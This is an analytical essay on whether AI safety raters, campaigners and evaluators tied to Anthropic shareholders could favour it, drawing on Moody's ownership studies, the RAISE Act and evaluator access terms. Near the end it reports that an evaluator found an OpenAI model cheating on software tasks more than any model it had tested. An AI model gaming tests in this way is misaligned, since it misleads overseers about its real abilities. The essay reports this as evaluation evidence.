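A rater can also be slow to deliver bad news. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant so far. The old version committed the company to pausing development if the required safeguards were not in place. The Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for retreating from that commitment, but their criticism appeared in July, five months after the change. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on June 3, and still listed that edition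 as its current one in early December. Anyone who looked up Anthropic's grade when the company went public in November saw a judgment based on evidence more than five months old.

A fixed timetable delays bad news, but equally for every developer. A rater that chooses when to update can act within a week for one company and delay for another by saying it needs more clarity.

Finally, reviewers must choose which incidents count. The summer edition added one indicator for major safety incidents and another for military use. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. There is no agreed way to weigh lawsuits over suicides against a reported role in an air strike, and the weight a reviewer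 gives each will affect which developer ranks higher.

Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, a B−, against a C for OpenAI. A year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition, OpenAI had led that domain with a B, and Anthropic had the same B−. The lawsuits explain OpenAI's drop at least as well as favouritism does, and outsiders can't tell which is responsible because reviewers grade whole domains rather than single indicators.

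### Moody's and its shareholders

The closest evidence on whether such ties affect grades comes from credit rating agencies, which rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's, one of the two largest, became a listed company in October 2000. Over the next decade, its biggest shareholders were Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which owned 16.4% on average, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, which owned 6.9%. Both also owned shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

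*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compared ratings by Moody's and its closest competitor, Standard and Poor's (S&P), on 9,550 bonds issued from 2001 to 2010. Comparing two ratings of the same bond largely controls for differences in quality between bonds. A bond counted as related to Moody's if Berkshire or Davis had held at least 5% of Moody's for three years and had kept at least 0.25% of its portfolio in the bond's issuer in each of the past four quarters. Moody's rated the 927 related bonds 0.467 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher relative to S&P. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's made it about 71 days later for related bonds.

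The rating advantage depended on the strength of the tie. It was 0.73 notches for the tenth of related issuers in which Moody's owners had the largest stakes. Companies held by Moody's more transient large shareholders got no significant advantage.

These figures come from the March 2015 working paper. The abstract of the published version, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, repeats the main finding and adds that it also holds against ratings from Fitch, a third agency. The abstract does not give the 0.467 notches or the 71 days, so those are best treated as the working paper's estimates. The working paper also reported significant evidence that S&P favoured companies in which a large shareholder of S&P's parent had invested, but the published abstract calls this "some weak evidence".

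Kedia and colleagues tested whether the high ratings arose because Buffett is good at picking sound companies and Moody's is good at recognising them. They looked at companies in which Berkshire or Davis had been heavily invested both before and after Moody's listed. Before the listing, Moody's gave these companies' new bonds no significant advantage over S&P's ratings. It did afterwards, when the same investors owned part of Moody's.

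A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead. An earlier study, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014), found that Moody's became more favourable to issuers in general after it listed. Its ratings of its owners' companies would therefore look more lenient even if it showed them no special favour. The main test addresses this by comparing related bonds with unrelated ones and allowing for changes from quarter to quarter.

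The evidence did not support another possible explanation, that Moody's knew more about its owners' companies than S&P did. The data did not show Moody's higher ratings going with a lower estimated risk of default, or its rating changes moving the price of default insurance more than usual. This evidence is weaker than a finding that the favoured bonds defaulted as often as others. Nobody could test that, because none of the related new bonds defaulted within two years.

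Disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough. Berkshire's and Davis's large holdings were public, yet a higher rating from Moody's lowered the interest rate on related bonds about as much as on unrelated ones, so investors apparently didn't discount ratings where Moody's had a conflict. The favourable ratings saved an average issuer roughly $400,000 a year.

Moody's denied the charge. Its spokesman told the Financial Times that common ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" and that the company kept its analysts separate from its commercial side (Alloway, 2014, *Moody's in new conflict of interest claim*). Rajgopal described the evidence as statistical and circumstantial. He thought the cause could be subconscious, or could lie with the companies seeking the rating.

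Later work mostly supports the finding, but estimates of its size differ. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* compared Berkshire's companies with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other companies used to estimate what their ratings would have been without the tie. The advantage peaked at nearly two notches by 2005 and then faded. That peak is about four times the earlier estimate, which was an average over several years and so would naturally be lower.

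Jiang (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model*, objected that singling out two shareholders could exaggerate their effect, since the same companies often shared other owners with Moody's. He measured ties through more than 1,500 institutional shareholders for 11,364 new bonds issued from 2001 to 2016. Favourable treatment was statistically significant mainly for well-connected companies with sound credit, and risky borrowers got little of it. He suggested that overrating a risky bond would endanger Moody's reputation more than overrating a safe one. The advantage was also smaller among the best-connected tenth of companies, where Berkshire's holdings were concentrated. Jiang thought public concern about Buffett's stake may have made Moody's more careful.

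### What carries over to a nonprofit

Moody's owners, not Moody's itself, held shares in the companies it rated. The case is therefore most like that of a nonprofit whose funder holds Anthropic shares, and is only indirect evidence about a nonprofit that holds them itself. Nobody has shown that Berkshire or Davis asked for anything, but the ratings still moved, so a nonprofit can't dismiss the concern just because its funder never comments on drafts.

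Funders may have more influence than shareholders. Berkshire owned about a sixth of Moody's but could not easily have shut it down. A donor who provides half of a small nonprofit's budget can nearly shut it down by not renewing a grant.

Other parts of the comparison fail. Bond issuers pay agencies for their ratings, and *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes the common argument that this distorts the agencies' incentives. A nonprofit that grades developers without being asked receives no such fee. Moody's was also a profit-seeking company that gave some of its analysts stock options, while people who join a safety nonprofit usually care about the risks they study. Effective altruists argued in 2025 about how far such motives protect against bias, and a study of bond analysts can't settle that question.

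The owner's aims also matter. Buffett presumably wanted his companies to borrow cheaply. Tallinn intends to spend his gains on AI safety, so an overly lenient rating of a dangerous developer would work against his stated purpose. But he might sincerely believe that the world is safer if Anthropic wins, in which case his financial interest and his beliefs would both favor Anthropic. A rater that shared this belief would have trouble noticing the influence on its ratings.

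A rater with a sector-wide holding might grade every developer leniently to avoid alarming customers and legislators, similar to the general leniency found in 2014. There is little sign of that in the current ratings. The best grade in the Index is a C+, and three of the nine developers failed.

### Tallinn's links to both raters

Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He also led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, according to the EA Forum. Reviewers, not Tallinn, assign the grades, and the institute says it chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. But the institute's staff select the indicators and compile the evidence. The summer 2026 report describes the institute without naming any funders, and the report's table of contents has no entry for the institute's financial ties.

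That gap is strange, because in its latest survey the institute asks developers whether the outside testers of their models have financial or governance ties to the developer or depend on it commercially. Publishing a page with its own answers to the same questions would take the institute almost no effort.

SaferAI's ties are harder to establish. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, says that Tallinn is its main funder, that an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects including the ratings method, and that it has published no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. These claims are serious, but the essay is careless. It gives $336 million first as Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2017 and later as its grants to all causes since 2011. Both can't be right, because Coefficient Giving also funds other causes. The essay's account of SaferAI's funding therefore needs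 confirmation from SaferAI before anyone relies on it.

The essay also says SaferAI downgraded Anthropic three times, but the scores it lists (2.2, 1.9 and 1.7 out of 5) show only two drops. The last score is consistent with the 34% in SaferAI's own paper. SaferAI did lower Anthropic's score at least once between October 2024 and July 2025, and it lowered Google DeepMind's in the same period. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers' commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

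The two ratings are also not fully independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's reviewers do their own scoring. If SaferAI's criteria favoured Anthropic, the Index's scores would partly reflect that bias. Their agreement that Anthropic has the best framework is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two raters had worked separately.

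### Whether Anthropic scores high because it is safer

The best reply to these concerns is that Anthropic may deserve its ranking. Investors worried about AI risk had reason to prefer a company that took the risk seriously, so a careful developer would attract safety-minded shareholders even if every rater were fair.

Some of Anthropic's lead comes from things anyone can check. It was the only one of the 12 companies SaferAI rated to document anything like an executive risk officer, and it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. The raters also don't protect Anthropic from criticism. It had the best grade in every domain in the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, but six months later OpenAI had overtaken it in risk assessment. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A− in summer 2025 to B in summer 2026.

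Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks, by contrast, rose from C to B− over the same year, even though it had retreated from its pause commitment. Google DeepMind's grade also rose two steps, from D+ to C, and OpenAI's rose one. Its main competitors therefore shared most of Anthropic's rise, whether because frameworks improved or because reviewers became more generous.

Harsh scores are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because a rater can score the whole industry harshly and still favor one company. The rivalry effect depends only on how a developer compares with its competitors. A customer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT learns from SaferAI that Anthropic has the best framework, whether its score is 34% or 84%.

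Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points in the Index, a little more than one step on the letter scale. If a step were loosely comparable to a notch, a bias of 0.467 notches would still leave Anthropic clearly first. A bias of two notches would more than explain its lead over OpenAI, but not its lead over Meta. The Moody's evidence therefore gives some reason to doubt the size of the gap between the top developers, but little reason to think bias explains the whole ranking.

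### A test for AI ratings

Nobody can repeat the Moody's comparison for Tallinn's existing ties, because there are no grades from before he invested in Anthropic to compare with later ones. He invested in 2021, and SaferAI's first ratings, which put Anthropic in first place, came out in October 2024, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The first Index followed a month later.

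New ties will probably form in 2027, once Anthropic's employees can give away most of their shares. Some raters will accept the gifts and others won't, which would create the comparison that is missing today. The test needs Anthropic's lead, meaning its score minus the average score of the other developers, from a rater that took the gift and a rater that did not, both before and after. In this invented example, both raters score out of 100:

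| | Anthropic | Average of the others | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater that takes the gift, before | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Rater that takes the gift, after | 66 | 46 | 20 |
| Rater without a tie, before | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Rater without a tie, after | 58 | 46 | 12 |

Estimated bias = (20 − 15) − (12 − 10) = 3 points

The rater that took the gift already favoured Anthropic by five points more than the other rater did. Because that difference predates the gift, the test attributes it to the rater's criteria or opinions. Anthropic's lead then grew in both raters' scores. The two-point rise from the rater without a tie is the best available estimate of how much Anthropic really improved. A further three-point rise appeared only in the scores of the rater that took the gift. In the Moody's studies, S&P corresponds to the rater without a tie, the unrelated bonds to the other developers,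 and the listing date to the date of the gift.

A rater that expects a gift may score more leniently before it arrives, which would inflate the "before" score and hide the bias. Scores from 2024 and early 2025, when Anthropic was worth far less, are therefore a safer baseline than scores from late 2026. A rater that changes its criteria should rescore the old evidence under the new ones. If the raters' scales aren't similar, the analyst must first convert their scores to a common unit.

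The test should also cover timing. In the summer edition, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. An analyst could count the days between each of these changes and each rater lowering that developer's score. If a rater with Anthropic money took two months longer to lower Anthropic's score than the other three, and a rater without Anthropic money did not, that would closely resemble the 71 days at Moody's.

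A rough test for favouritism in SaferAI's scoring is possible now. SaferAI has published its score, reasoning and supporting quotations for each of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Experts with no ties to any developer could score the same quotations with the company names removed. If SaferAI's scores exceeded theirs by more for Anthropic than for the other 11 companies, that would suggest favouritism. The experts would still recognise some quotations, and the test can't detect bias in the choice of criteria. For the Index, the institute could confidentially show an outside analyst its reviewers' individual grades and a list of each reviewer's ties.

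Bond ratings can also be checked against outcomes, because borrowers eventually repay or default. Safety ratings have no comparable test, short of a serious accident that everyone hopes never happens. Measures of how models behave are a partial substitute. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. If a rater's extra generosity towards Anthropic predicted better behaviour from Anthropic's later models, better information would be a likelier explanation than bias. But a company can have well-behaved models and poor security or governance, so safety ratings would never match model behaviour exactly.

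With so few raters and developers, only a large bias could be detected. Kedia and colleagues had 927 related bonds, whereas the Index produces six domain grades for Anthropic twice a year. A bias of half a step could persist for years without anyone being able to prove it.

The test would also miss distortion caused by which raters get funded. Suppose donors with Anthropic shares give mostly to raters that already admire Anthropic. Those raters could hire more staff, cover more companies and publish more often, while sceptical raters ran short of money. Readers would then see a growing number of ratings with Anthropic on top, even if every rater graded honestly. The estimated bias would still be zero, because no rater had changed a grade.

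## Campaigning against named developers and for rules that fall unevenly

A rater has to grade every developer on its list, so readers can at least compare the grades, but a campaigning group picks its own targets. With a dozen staff, it might manage two or three serious campaigns a year, and it can leave a company alone for years without saying anything false. If it owns Anthropic shares, the rivalry effect gives it a financial reason to campaign against OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

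Campaigns for new laws can favour one developer too, but this is harder to see, because a law needn't name any company.

### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and completed its restructuring as a for-profit company in October 2025. The plan had worried many other nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. One critic was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. The group published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and organised an open letter, with more than 10,000 signatures, asking for transparency about the restructuring, according to Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

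Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was fighting OpenAI's restructuring in court, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence), according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Encode, an AI safety group, got one in early August 2025 and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, got another addressed to him personally. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that OpenAI asked for all of the Midas Project's funding sources, including when and how much each donor had given. OpenAI also demanded every communication mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed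 a supporting brief, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The nonprofits called the demands intimidation. The breadth of the demands is documented, but the claim that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because OpenAI didn't need a full donor list to find out whether Musk paid for a campaign. OpenAI's suspicion that rivals were behind the criticism is also an inference, and several of the groups, including Encode and the Midas Project, denied taking any money from Musk.

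OpenAI's suspicions centred on Musk and Meta, but a group that held Anthropic shares would have had a real tie to a competitor to disclose. OpenAI could then have answered the group's questions about the restructuring by talking about the shares, even though the questions would have been just as good.

Heavier criticism of OpenAI in 2025 is weak evidence of favouritism towards Anthropic, because Anthropic had no nonprofit parent and so no comparable restructuring to oppose. It is fairer to compare how a group responded to something both companies did. For instance, both weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, so a group that ran a petition over this against only one of them should be able to explain why.

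### How a costly rule can make a company money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a company might welcome an expense that falls harder on its rivals. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It profits immediately without having to drive anyone out of business, whereas a company that sells below cost to ruin a rival must first take losses. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the leader almost nothing.

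The leader can even bear some of the cost and still come out ahead. Write m for the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), k for the fraction of that rise that reaches the market price, and c for the rise in the leader's average cost. If the leader keeps its output unchanged, the rule pays when:

k × m > c

Suppose a rule adds $4 to the rivals' cost per unit and $1 to the leader's. If the price rises by half of the $4, the leader collects $2 more per unit and keeps $1 of it after its own added cost. If the price rises by only a fifth of the $4, or 80 cents, the leader loses 20 cents per unit. The price rises by a larger fraction of the rivals' added cost when customers are less sensitive to price.

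AI fits this model imperfectly. The sector has several large developers rather than one, and many safety rules impose fixed costs, such as a testing team or an annual report, that are about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Fixed costs don't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so they give rivals no direct reason to raise prices. They can still help the leader if they drive some small firms out of business or deter new ones from starting.

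Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described the politics in *Bootleggers and Baptists* the same year, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they remove the legal competition for a day. Yandle had earlier reviewed costly regulations for the government, and was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in abolishing the rules.

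In Yandle's account, Baptists and bootleggers are separate groups that both want Sunday closing laws, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers for profit. In AI, safety organisations are in the Baptists' position, and developers that profit from a rule are in the bootleggers'. A safety organisation that owns Anthropic shares is in both positions when it supports a rule that Anthropic profits from. This can make it less persuasive, since part of the Baptists' credibility comes from having no whiskey to sell, though the rule may still be a good one.

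### New York's $500 million line

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts most of the burden on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) divide as follows:

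| Duty or penalty | Developers at or below $500m | Developers above $500m |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Register with the state and help pay for the new office | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1m, then up to $3m for each repeat | No | Yes |

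The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 instead counted a company as large if it had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The revenue threshold came from California's SB 53, a similar law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

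The change helped well-funded start-ups with few sales. A company that had spent $150 million on computing and earned $40 million a year would be a large developer under the first version but not the second. The change hurt any established company that trains one advanced model cheaply. A software firm with $2 billion in revenue that had spent only $80 million on computing would have avoided the first version's main duties but not the second's.

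Anthropic gained no edge over its main competitors from the change, because OpenAI, Google and Meta are also far above the revenue threshold, as is xAI, since the law counts the revenue of its owner, SpaceX. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for start-ups. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so it was supporting a burden that would fall on it but not on most start-ups.

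The exemption still benefits Anthropic. Start-ups are among its most important customers, according to the same statement, and the exemption also protects its reputation. Amodei said the company didn't want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

Any advantage to Anthropic is more likely to be over developers just above the law's threshold. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $600 million in revenue spends 1.7% of it on complying. Anthropic, with the $65 billion in annualized revenue it had reached by August 2026, would spend about 0.015%. Anthropic also publishes a safety framework already, so the law mostly requires what it does anyway, while a developer that publishes little has more to do. The law charges large developers for the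 new office "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify the basis for dividing the cost. Equal shares would take the largest percentage of revenue from the smallest of these developers.

Even so, the sums are tiny. At a 15% discount rate, $10 million a year forever is worth about $67 million today, or 0.004% of Anthropic's value at its listing. The holder of a $100 million stake would lose about $4,400. That holder would have a serious financial interest in the law only if RAISE moved substantial business between developers, and reporting duties seem unlikely to do that.

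OpenAI supported the signed law too. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the combination of New York's and California's laws "a big step in the right direction" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). A nonprofit's support for RAISE is therefore very weak evidence of which developer it favours.

### Who gains from other kinds of rule

The unit a threshold is measured in can matter more than the number. A limit set in computing operations covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, so a rule that covers only the leaders today may cover their smaller rivals in a few years. Under a limit set in dollars spent on computing, developers can train larger models each year without being covered, because the same money buys more computing.

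Licensing has more potential to favour one company. Under the invented licensing rule above, the leading developer's shareholders gained while the sector shrank. Anthropic's own proposals are partly similar. In July 2026 it said that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. If approval takes months, the developer with the best approved model keeps its lead for those months. That developer could be Anthropic, but a leader also has the most to lose from a refusal. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

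OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

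SB 3444 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, which includes Anthropic's, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Backs Illinois Bill Limiting AI Lab Liability for Mass Deaths* (2026). So Anthropic argued against a protection it would have received. Its shareholders could still benefit if insurers and customers think its models are the least likely to cause a disaster, because liability would then cost OpenAI more than Anthropic. Liability weighs most on rich developers, because a company with $50 million can't pay a $1 billion judgment and bankruptcy limits its loss. Compulsory insurance could reverse that, since a small company might not be able to afford the premium.

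Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would help developers that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic, and hurt those that release open ones, such as Mistral and DeepSeek. A law could impose such a limit without mentioning open models. If it required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, developers of open-weight models could not comply, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks.

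Export controls mainly affect competition between countries. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, and its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called strict controls essential to American leadership. Such controls would hold back Chinese developers and reduce Nvidia's sales, but give Anthropic no obvious edge over OpenAI. An organisation with only Anthropic shares therefore gains if the controls work, but one that also holds shares in chip companies might lose. Amodei points out that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. The refusal also means that Anthropic has less to lose in China if relations get worse.

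### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist with AI investments, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

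Amodei answered a week later, writing that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but that Congress was too slow, so the company had supported a California law that applied only to the largest developers. It had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

In August 2026, Sacks said again that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow, and he called a proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided mostly with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules, though he conceded that big chains probably find it easier to comply.

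Anthropic openly campaigns for regulation. Sacks's claim about start-ups doesn't fit the two state laws, though. Both exempt small companies from their main duties, and OpenAI or Google can comply as easily as Anthropic can. His claim is more plausible for the stricter measures Anthropic has since proposed, especially if a regulator has to approve models before release. The description in Amodei's reply fits exemptions for small companies but not export controls, which slow foreign competitors, many of them smaller than Anthropic.

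Both sides are inferring the motive. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about AI's dangers. He is probably right, but a sincere person can still find the profitable version of a good rule more convincing than the alternatives.

### Political money in 2026

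Developers and their investors also paid to influence who writes the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the conflict was between two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

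Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be used to influence candidates' elections (Anthropic, 2026).

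The largest clash was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected that cause.

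OpenAI supported the RAISE Act as signed, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a network that attacked one of the bill's authors. Both facts are documented, but the claim that OpenAI was deliberately backing both sides is an inference, because Brockman gave personally and Leading the Future had criticised the earlier, stricter version of the bill. Critics can reasonably suspect that Anthropic's $40 million for public education frees other donors' money for elections. The restriction on Anthropic's own money doesn't rule that out, but it isn't evidence that it happened.

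### Testing a campaign for favouritism

A safety organisation accused of serving Anthropic can reply that the company happens to support good rules. Sometimes it can easily cite outside opinion in support. Two law professors who study AI liability, Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil, told Munis that SB 3444 set a very weak standard, and Weil called it "pretty indefensible". A nonprofit that opposed the bill was agreeing with them as much as with Anthropic. An organisation can also reply that it criticises OpenAI more because OpenAI behaves worse, which may be true and can be checked.

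A group with a stake in one developer can write down its standard before naming a company, then apply it to comparable conduct on both sides. Suppose a group that holds Anthropic shares wants to condemn Leading the Future for spending AI money heavily in a New York primary. If its standard is that AI money shouldn't decide local races, it must also condemn Public First, which spent nearly twice as much there. If it objects only to money spent against safety laws, it is judging the cause the money supports, and it should say so.

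When the group campaigns for a rule, it can ask whether it would defend the same threshold if Anthropic were on the other side of it. A proposal to audit only companies with more than $100 billion in revenue would cover Google and, based on 2026 sales, exempt Anthropic. The group would need to explain why the danger begins at $100 billion, and it would probably struggle to do so because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

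Counting criticisms can help, but only if the count allows for how often each company gave cause. In this invented example, the group's written standard covers 12 incidents at OpenAI and four at Anthropic:

| | Incidents that met the standard | Publicly criticised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Anthropic, even-handed group | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Anthropic, lenient group | 4 | 1 | 25% |

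The even-handed group treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, even though it criticised OpenAI three times as often. With so few incidents, the lenient group's apparent bias could be chance. A group that picked ten of the 16 cases at random would criticise Anthropic at most once about 12% of the time. Incidents also differ in seriousness, so someone without a stake should decide which ones meet the standard.

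Past disagreements between the group and the developer can also help show whether the group is independent. Amodei has said that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about California's stricter 2024 bill because it thought the required tests were too rigid, so a group that strongly backed the bill showed some independence at the time. If the group later acquires Anthropic shares and its positions start to change soon after Anthropic's do, its earlier record is a useful baseline for judging the change.

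The hardest campaigns to check are those a group decided not to run. The group can keep a dated list of the targets it considered and rejected, with a one-sentence reason for each, and show it to an outside reviewer once a year. If Anthropic appears on the list five times, always because the timing was wrong, the reviewer has reason to ask about it.

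## Access to unreleased models and private data

Evaluators are organisations that test AI models or check developers' claims about them. Unlike campaigning groups, which can build a case from public documents, evaluators usually need the developer's help, and the developer can usually refuse. Owning shares in one developer may affect which companies give an evaluator access, and so what the public learns about each of them.

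### What evaluators need from developers

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It also received the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. METR would have learned little from a test score alone, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours.

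*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR reviewed internal performance data, staff surveys, and figures on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Evaluators also need computing credits. Anthropic charged $125 for every million tokens (word fragments) that its Claude Mythos Preview model produced, so a test that generated a billion tokens would cost $125,000. A developer that supplies tokens free gives the evaluator something valuable.

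Most of this help is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says its members arrange outside assessment "where appropriate". The American and British government testing institutes also depend on developers' cooperation, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Governments have begun to gain firmer rights, but private nonprofits still have to ask developers for access. The European Union's AI Office acquired enforcement powers in August 2026, and a June 2026 American order provided for agencies to get up to 30 days of early access to test models' hacking abilities.

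### The terms evaluators accept

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR said it had changed no conclusions in response to their review, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on unpublished information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

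The terms were looser in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. No company had a right to approve the final text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But each could redact its own unpublished information, and could leave the study without public disclosure until it approved the release of that information. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need to be evaluated.

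Access to unreleased models and private data hasn't stopped METR from criticising the developers that grant it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The private version said a factor above two was plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

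METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

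### What evaluators say about money and shares

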